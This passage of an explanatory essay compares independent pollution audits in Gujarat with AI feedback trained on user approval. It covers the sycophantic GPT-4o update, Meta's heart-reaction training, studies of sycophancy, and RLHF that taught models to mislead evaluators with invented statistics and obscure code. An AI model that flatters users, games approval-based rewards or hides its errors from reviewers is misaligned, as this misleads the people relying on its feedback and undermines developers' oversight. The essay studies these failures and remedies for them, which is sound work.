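- Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the half of the auditors who came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

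Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across eight air and water pollutants.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of chimney dust readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The re-checks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some plants were cleaner than their audits suggested. Inventing a figure just below the limit pleased the plant's owners and saved the auditor the work of measuring.

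Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. Better firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement, and neither can the extra income making firms more honest in general.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties,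 such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit.

### Which of the four changes worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also argue, plausibly but without having tested it, that some changes would have failed on their own. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the re-checks.

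The evidence on accuracy pay is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues think the money made auditors more accurate. But the researchers had also used each auditor's first-year readings to demonstrate the pay formula, so auditors learned how far off they had been. That may have embarrassed or worried some into measuring properly. The mix of audit firms also changed between the two years.

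There is also tentative evidence that re-checks had an effect of their own. Firms with a recently re-checked client became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected anyone to check.

Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, before any study had separated the effects of the reform's parts. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee. Both organisations have an interest in the study's success, since its authors are affiliated with J-PAL and 3ie helped to fund it.

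India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment of auditors and bar those with personal or financial ties to a project, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. But Mongabay India (2025) notes that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid, and leave fees to later government guidelines. If plants pay their assigned auditors directly, they may still be able to offer more for a favorable report.

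### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

When OpenAI trains a model, it scores each answer using several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this addition weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

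A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose that the existing signals score an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the others share the rest, the honest answer's lead is

$$2(1-w) - 3w = 2 - 5w$$

The honest answer wins as long as $w$ is below 40%. If the weight starts at 25% and two separate changes each add ten percentage points, the flattering answer wins only when both changes are made. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and suspected that changes to the model's memory of users and to the freshness of its data also contributed. As in Gujarat, several changes came at once, so we can't tell from the update how much harm the thumbs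 signal did.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

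Here the users were the recipients and OpenAI's managers were the supervisors. The testers worked for OpenAI, so they weren't independent of the company, but they were outside judges of the conversations that users had rated. A tester can look at how the model treats an angry person without being angry themselves, and can compare the model with earlier versions.

OpenAI gave the user test more weight than it deserved. Such tests record users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much they use the model, and which of two side-by-side answers they prefer. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on at least the ratings, whether or not its answers have improved. The test therefore partly checked whether the training had worked, and provided little independent evidence of quality.

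The testers' warning was not very clear either. Some were worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they often do, blocking a release over any such doubt would stop many good updates too. But when the favourable evidence comes from the same kind of approval that shaped the model, even a vague objection from someone else is a good reason to look further.

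Not all users stayed on the same side of this conflict. OpenAI decided to act after two days of monitoring that included user feedback. People may like individual answers but dislike the pattern once they have seen it many times or others have pointed it out.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users eventually notice flattery and tire of it. It would do less for the student with the Corn Laws essay, who may never learn that the AI was wrong about Peel's party and could stay satisfied for years.

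In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI made promises that depended less on users. It said it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. It also planned an early test for users who wanted to comment.

OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

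Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would decide as the user's decision. For example, it might point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but still help. By the same reasoning, it should tell the student that her evidence contradicts her thesis and let her choose what to do.

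That standard still centres on the recipient, though on her considered opinion instead of her first reaction. Other people are covered mainly under harm minimisation and care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

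A written standard did not prevent the failure in 2025. An earlier Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act as "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. But the thumbs signal rewarded other behavior. Whether the new wording has more effect depends on which answers score highly in training and which test results can stop a release.

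OpenAI has since measured how well its models follow the Spec. It reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, and that GPT-4o was less compliant than the reasoning models of its time. It says some improvement was expected because the Spec changed after it trained the older models. The score covers the whole document, so a model could improve on it without becoming less sycophantic. OpenAI also wrote the standard, trained the models and ran the test, so it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the measurement, as Gujarat's re-checks were useful.

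### Meta's training on heart reactions

OpenAI did not say how much more its users approved of the sycophantic model, but Meta published figures for a similar kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which Meta AI users can leave by holding a finger on a message.

They argue that companies usually train chatbots on the judgements of hired annotators, whose priorities may differ from those of real users. They chose hearts partly because users who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people who already like the chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

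The researchers used three reward models. The first predicted the chance that a reply would get a heart. They trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because users leave a heart on only about one message in 1,000. The second predicted which of two replies annotators would find more helpful, and the third penalised unsafe replies.

During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring one to update it. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts per version.

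| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 16%, but that percentage has no clear meaning, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If the average scores are on the usual scale, the drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. This modest loss is the reward model's prediction, since the study didn't ask people to compare the replies.

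The goodbyes are harder to defend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. With the heaviest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. At the rates in the table, per million replies, it would say goodbye in about 20,800 more and gain 280 more hearts.

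Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight, and describe that version as a healthy balance. But its goodbyes had nearly tripled too, and both versions' replies contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original's. A tutor needs such questions to find out what a student meant, so even the milder version might be worse at giving feedback on an essay.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users left. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down replies that rightly refused a request. Predicting approval more accurately would not have corrected either fault, since users tend not to reward refusals and can't always tell when an answer is false.

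Length bias also played little part. The researchers had checked that the reward model hardly favoured longer replies, and average length changed by no more than 2%. The tone changed most, becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. A developer who removes length bias from a reward model may therefore still reward warmth that adds nothing.

The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people often want a cheerful tone. The study doesn't show how the same training would affect comments on a research paper or a computer program.

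### Selection, payment and training

A student or author who can choose among several AI reviewers may pick the most flattering, as plants could pick a lenient auditor. The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper the same AI reviewer, so authors couldn't choose a flattering one. But the company selling such a system still has to please the conference, which may want contented authors. In Gujarat, the regulator had a reason to want accurate audits, and a central fund paid auditors the same fee whatever they found in the first year.

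Training affects a judge more permanently than payment does. Gujarat's auditors could be lenient at one plant and honest at another in the same season, depending on the terms of each audit. A model trained on approval keeps its habits even with people who never rate anything, including a teacher or an editor who would prefer blunt criticism. Removing the thumbs-up button would not change them, so the developer would have to retrain the model or go back to an older one. But a developer can do that for everyone at once. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, while Gujarat's new guidelines came several years after the experiment.

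Random assignment would therefore help AI feedback less than it helped audits. It stops authors from choosing the kindest reviewer, but if developers have trained all the available models on approval, feedback from any of them may be too kind.

Re-checks are more useful, though they work differently for auditors and trained models. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat a reading has a reason to measure carefully the first time. With a trained model, it is the developer who has a reason to respond, and re-checks improve the model's feedback only if they influence its training or the decision to release it.

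They are also harder to carry out. Two laboratories can measure the same waste water with the same equipment, but experts disagree about comments on a paper, as they did when they judged the reviews of Nature-family papers. An expert can confirm that a reference is invented or that a program crashes much more easily than that a paper lacks novelty. Rewarding the model for matching the experts' opinion would also reward it for copying their biases.

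Developers also shouldn't ignore recipients' opinions as completely as Gujarat's new system ignored the plants'. The regulator could learn nothing useful about pollution from a plant's satisfaction with an audit. But a programmer who rejects a comment on her code may have found a real mistake in the comment, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the dirtiest plants. Similarly, a conference or a funder can reject a weak paper or proposal. A student who gets an accurate but unwelcome comment on a first draft faces no such penalty, and she can paste the essay into a friendlier chatbot.

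## Reward models trained on recipients' ratings of feedback

A chatbot may be friendlier because its developer trained it on recipients' ratings. The bias estimates from NeurIPS 2022 allow a rough calculation of how strongly such training could favour the wrong feedback. Suppose that an author's rating of a review is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{favourable verdict} + \text{padding} + \text{noise}$$

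A favourable verdict adds 1.41 points to a rating and padding adds 0.56, the effects Goldberg and colleagues measured. Quality has a standard deviation of 0.76 points, and noise averages zero.

Suppose an author receives two reviews of the same paper. Review A is of average quality, recommends acceptance and is heavily padded. Review B is short and recommends rejection, but its quality is one standard deviation higher, which puts it ahead of about 84% of reviews. A's verdict adds 1.41 points to its rating and its padding adds 0.56, for a total of 1.97. B's quality adds 0.76, so A is rated 1.21 points higher. If one point on the rating scale equals one point of Bradley–Terry score, the author prefers A 77% of the time. Without the biases toward acceptance and padding, the author would prefer B 68% of the time.

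| Biases in the ratings | A's lead over B | How often the author prefers B, the better review |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and padding | 1.21 | 23% |
| Verdict only | 0.65 | 34% |
| Padding only | −0.20 | 55% |
| Neither | −0.76 | 68% |

The verdict accounts for most of the gap between A and B. To match A, B would have to be 2.6 standard deviations better than the average review, and only about one review in 200 is that good.

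The calculation combines the effect of verdicts on authors' ratings with the effect of padding on outsiders' ratings, and nobody has measured how authors react to padding. It also assumes that the two effects can be added together, although an author who is pleased with a verdict might not care about length. Some of the 1.41 points may be justified, because authors can spot misreadings that other raters miss. People wrote all the reviews, so AI feedback could produce larger or smaller effects.

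Treating one rating point as one Bradley–Terry point is also a convenience, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, because it implies more noise than Goldberg and colleagues found. With their noise estimate, the author would prefer A 82% of the time with the biases and B 72% of the time without them.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

Collecting more ratings would not help, because it averages out noise but not a bias that most raters share. A reward model fitted to enough of these ratings would score A 1.21 points higher than B every time. A system that always picks the higher score would therefore never choose B, although the authors would choose it in 23% of comparisons.

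Suppose an AI reviewer writes a review like A 20% of the time and one like B 80% of the time. If it writes four reviews and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps an A whenever at least one of the four is an A, which happens 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). With 16 reviews, the chance is 97%.

Training has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard method that raises a model's reward while keeping it close to the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model writes reply $y$ with probability

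$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y) \, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ (beta) is the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training multiplies the odds of writing an A by $e^{1.21\beta}$. The share of A's rises from 20% to 46% when $\beta$ is 1, 74% when it is 2, and 97% when it is 4. Strong training is harmful only when the reward favors the wrong output. If the reward model had neither bias, training with $\beta$ at 4 would reduce the share of A's to about 1%.

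Real replies vary in kind and score. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than replies that don't, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. With weak training, this happens when those replies have a higher average reward. With strong training, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. If the original model almost never flatters, training has little flattery to amplify.

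The researchers also tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When a model chose the best of several replies, having more replies to choose from made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

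Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies. A rater may share the user's mistake, and this is most likely when the rater is the user. The student who believes that famine alone repealed the Corn Laws will probably prefer a report that accepts her thesis, while a hired rater might not. They have not tested the conjecture, but it applies directly to recipients' ratings of feedback. The NeurIPS data are consistent with it, since only authors' ratings clearly followed the verdict. However, those authors may have been disappointed rather than mistaken, and no one trained a model on their ratings.

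### Feedback that follows the user's wishes

The calculation predicts that models trained on people's preferences will judge work more favorably when the person asking seems to want praise. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They asked again, adding that they really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the originals.

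The assistants often commented more positively on the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negatively when the user disliked it. But a good teacher may also speak more gently to a poem's author than to a stranger. GPT-4 compared how positive the comments were, so the test can't distinguish using a kinder tone from leaving out faults. Counting how many known errors the assistant mentions in each case would be more informative.

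To see whether human preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Sycophancy in feedback rose as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but it was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers used the reward model to choose among another model's replies, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the user's mistakes, so the reward model didn't favour every kind of sycophancy.

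More recent studies show that the problem persists in a different form. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covered the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more considerations in favour of what people were already inclined to do than against it, and newer models did so about as much as older ones. Some of that imbalance could be justified, because people may lean towards the better option.

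In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal choices such as naming a cat or accepting a job. When users said they had settled on an option, the models agreed that it was the better choice 24 percentage points more often than when asked neutrally. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. But many newer models agreed less often when the user ended the question with "right?". GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 when users said they had settled on an option, although both wordings reveal the same preference.

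This may be because developers trained newer models to resist a familiar kind of leading question. A model could then pass a test that used this wording but still flatter users who phrased things differently. Despite the paper's title, Parikh did not ask for comments on anyone's work, and the choices had no right answer. Developers testing an AI reviewer should still vary how their prompts convey the author's hopes.

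Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included feedback on people's own writing. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with a version of the model. In the other, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback.

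| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy on factual questions when users pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore learn to score the most accurate version lower, but it might do little to push an ordinary model towards extreme flattery.

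The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions, so there is no sign that the less popular feedback was more useful for this task. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the emails from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, which could miss small differences. Most adults can also write a decent complaint without much help, whereas accurate criticism can help more with a research paper that contains a hidden mistake.

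### Training that makes mistakes harder to spot

A system can win approval by making its mistakes harder to find, as well as by flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They scored the answers with reward models trained on people's ratings. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of its tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

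Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table compares the models before and after training. Its last two columns show how often people approved work that was wrong.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before | Wrong work approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
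| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the evaluators wrote. Neither vanity nor laziness explains the result, because the evaluators had no personal stake in the answers and spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as on the earlier work.

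But part of the result probably comes from faults in the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text, which kept the model from learning to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

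With a newer language model and the full story given to both models, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer language model and the short stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall.

Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human judgements. The programming result may still hold, although the code also cut short about a third of those problems. The researchers accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened with feedback from users. They dispute the size of the effect in an ordinary training process with hired raters.

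The same fault could easily occur in training for feedback. A reward model that is given an AI reviewer's comments but not the student's essay can't check whether the comments are true, so it can only reward comments that sound right. Giving it the essay is not always enough. It also needs some knowledge of history to recognise that the comment about Peel's party is false, and it may need the rest of the program to judge a comment on code. The recipient's thumbs-up can't supply this information if she lacks it too.

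### Planted bugs in the training of CriticGPT

OpenAI had tried to give raters that missing information in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticised code written by ChatGPT. Hired programmers put subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

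The same programmers then ranked several AI critiques of the damaged code. They knew what was wrong with it, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found the bug. A reward model learned to predict their overall rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to score well on it. CriticGPT therefore learned from the preferences of people who knew at least one bug that a good critique had to mention.

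This information seems to have mattered. When the code had no planted bug, the programmers agreed less about which critique was better, and critic models trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automatic tests. In human evaluations, CriticGPT found more of the planted bugs than hired reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

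The programmers also rated their own descriptions of the bugs and, despite knowing about the bugs, gave those descriptions higher scores than independent raters did. They overrated something they had a stake in, much as authors overrate a review that favours their paper, although the programmers weren't receiving feedback on their work.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The longer a critique was, the more likely it was to catch the real bug, but also to include an invented one. OpenAI therefore had CriticGPT write 28 possible critiques of each program and keep the one with the highest value of

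$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

The researchers could make critiques longer or shorter by changing $\lambda$, without retraining the model. Their settings produced averages of two to five comments per critique, and they normally used the one that averaged four. They didn't know which setting helped raters most. When programmers started from CriticGPT's critique, they removed some of its invented bugs and still caught about as many real ones.

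Tests of CriticGPT also showed how much an unaided rater can miss. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in a ChatGPT answer that one rater had called "flawless", a second rater who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. Bad criticisms may have persuaded some of the second raters, and CriticGPT selected the answers it flagged. But OpenAI would have used the original ratings to train ChatGPT, so even a modest number of missed errors could reinforce faulty answers.

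### One checker for training and another for people

By late 2025, OpenAI was using AI reviewers both to train its code-writing models and to comment on developers' code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that each job needs a different reviewer design.

In training, the checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. The company can also give it extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer was supposed to do. A reviewer that comments on people's code has to handle unclear goals and each project's own conventions, and it must raise far fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both jobs could make both fail. For example, a code-writing model trained too hard to pass the checker might become overcautious and frustrate the people who use it.

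The argument is sensible, but OpenAI's post reports no experiment that compares one shared checker with two separate ones. False alarms in training can also do harm, because a model that loses points for imaginary bugs may learn to avoid good code. Even with separate instructions, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might overlook its own mistakes or learn to evade its own checks. OpenAI watches for this by comparing uptake on AI-written and human-written code, which also relies partly on recipients' judgement.

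The same division would suit feedback on essays and papers. During training, a checker could have access to the marking scheme, the answers to factual questions and a list of planted errors. The student would never see its output, so it could be blunt. Her ratings could then help decide how many comments the finished system shows her and how it words them, but they should have less influence on which criticisms count as true. Even then, like the code review filter, a filter trained only on rejections could hide correct but unwelcome comments.

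### Removing the verdict and the padding

The simplest way to reduce outcome bias is to hide the verdict until the recipient has rated the comments. In the worked example, this would raise the better review's chances from 23% to 55% if it removed the bias entirely. It probably wouldn't, because a comment that an essay's evidence contradicts its thesis is bad news with or without a grade. Authors in Teo and colleagues' study also accepted praise more readily than criticism of single points. ALMA's surveys don't isolate the effect of hiding the ranks, because the raters changed at the same time.

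A developer can instead leave the verdict visible and estimate its effect. Goldberg and colleagues mention an existing algorithm for removing this bias from authors' ratings, though they did not apply it to the NeurIPS data. One simple approach is to add the verdict and the length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma(v_A - v_B) + \delta(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

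Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $q$ is a review's quality, $v$ is 1 if its verdict is favourable and 0 if not, and $\ell$ is its length. The model estimates $\gamma$ and $\delta$, the effects of verdict and length on people's choices. The developer then trains the AI reviewer on $q$ alone.

Good work deserves favourable reviews, and a review that finds more faults usually needs more words. If the favourable or longer reviews in the data really are better, the model may remove some of the credit they earned for quality along with the bias. For example, if only 1 of the 1.41 points for a favourable verdict is bias, and the rest reflects misreadings that authors noticed in the unfavourable reviews, subtracting all 1.41 would penalise accurate favourable reviews by 0.41 points.

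Length is easier to handle because researchers can change it without changing the content. Padding added 487 words to the average NeurIPS review and 0.56 points to its rating, or about 0.11 points per 100 words. Someone training a reward model could subtract that amount without penalising a long review for having more to report, as long as length has the same effect for useful text as for filler. A correction based on ordinary reviews, where longer reviews tend to have more substance, could easily be too large. The right correction may also differ between groups, since developers were less likely to act on long comments.

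CriticGPT's adjustment for length, by contrast, let OpenAI balance missed bugs against invented ones. It didn't estimate how far raters overvalued length, and OpenAI tested it on code written by ChatGPT rather than by people. Correcting for length would also leave in place any reward for warmth, of the kind seen with Meta's heart reactions.

### Ratings given after the consequences

Recipients might judge feedback better once they know what came of it. A student who accepted the change to Peel's party might approve of the comment at first, then regret it when her teacher marks the sentence wrong. Because waiting for outcomes is slow, *RLHS* (2025) proposes training with simulated hindsight.

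This remedy works best for false corrections that somebody later exposes. It would not help if the teacher also missed the mistake. It also would not protect other people affected by the work, because a programmer who dismissed a warning may never hear about the user who lost files. If the consequences are simulated, the result also depends on whether the simulation includes those people and correctly predicts what happens to them.

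Hindsight could even make outcome bias worse. A student with a good grade may credit the feedback, and one with a bad grade may blame it. ALMA's applicants seem to have reacted to their ranks this way. It would be better to ask recipients about one consequence of one comment, such as whether a suggested change to a program caused an error. Researchers could test this by having the same recipients rate the same comments before and after an independent expert checks them.

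### Experts and planted errors as a source of reward

Outside experts' ratings should be largely free of outcome bias, but padding can still impress them, and they can be deceived. Sharma and colleagues had crowd-workers compare convincing replies that endorsed a misconception with replies that corrected it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They hadn't asked the question themselves, but they also weren't experts and couldn't look anything up, so the result is better evidence about outsiders in general than about people who know the subject.

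Padding has less influence when raters judge one criticism at a time, as the scientists did for the Nature-family papers. The scientists judged feedback on real people's work, but Kim and colleagues did not use those judgements to train a reviewer. Time is one obstacle, since 100,000 judgements at about seven minutes each would take nearly 12,000 hours.

If a developer plants an error in a piece of work, raters can be told about a flaw they might otherwise miss, and an automatic check can often recognise whether a comment found it. But a system that gets a reward for every error it finds and no penalty for false alarms has an incentive to complain about everything. Suppose that a report with five comments finds a planted error 60% of the time and includes one false alarm, while a report with 15 comments finds it 80% of the time and includes six. The longer report gets a higher reward on average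 unless the penalty for each false alarm is at least 4% of the reward for finding the error. The developer needs clean copies or experts to count the false alarms, and someone has to decide how serious they are.

CriticGPT is evidence that planted errors can improve training, at least for short programs written by an AI. For papers and grant proposals written by people, researchers have used planted errors to test existing reviewers. Training on planted errors could also teach a reviewer to look for the kinds of mistakes that are easy to plant. It might become excellent at finding altered numbers but still fail to notice when an essay's argument doesn't work.

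### Combining rewards

A developer can add several of these signals so that approval is only part of the reward. Meta and OpenAI did this when they trained chatbots on users' reactions, but a charming comment can still score higher than a true one if the signals are weighted badly.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's mistake. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example with reviews A and B, the penalty would be 1.21 points, which would cancel A's lead and keep the share of A's at 20%. Their result is theoretical, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a model chose among several replies.

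For feedback, the penalty would have to apply only to undeserved praise. Penalising all agreement would teach an AI reviewer to find fault with good essays. The developer would need to know how good the work was to tell deserved praise from undeserved, but that is what the reviewer is supposed to find out. Planting errors in the work could help, because praise for a passage that contains one is clearly undeserved.

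The signals can also be combined in sequence, with a separate check first rejecting false comments and recipients' ratings then helping to choose among the rest. A student's approval could influence whether the system explained a problem gently or briefly, but the check would still reject the false correction about Peel's party, even if she approved of it. The system would also need a reward for raising the serious problems, or it could please her by making only true but trivial comments.

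Researchers have measured several of these signals on feedback about people's work, but no published experiment appears to have trained a feedback system on different combinations of them and compared the results with an independent measure. Trębacz and colleagues trained a reviewer for code, but their post gives no details of its rewards. A university could run such an experiment on essays by training one system on students' ratings alone and another on a check of each comment followed by students' ratings. It would then randomly assign students to one of the two systems and compare their revised drafts and their results on a later test. The check would be the weak point, because checking every comment during training would require an AI judge, which might be too lenient, like the one in PeerReview Bench.
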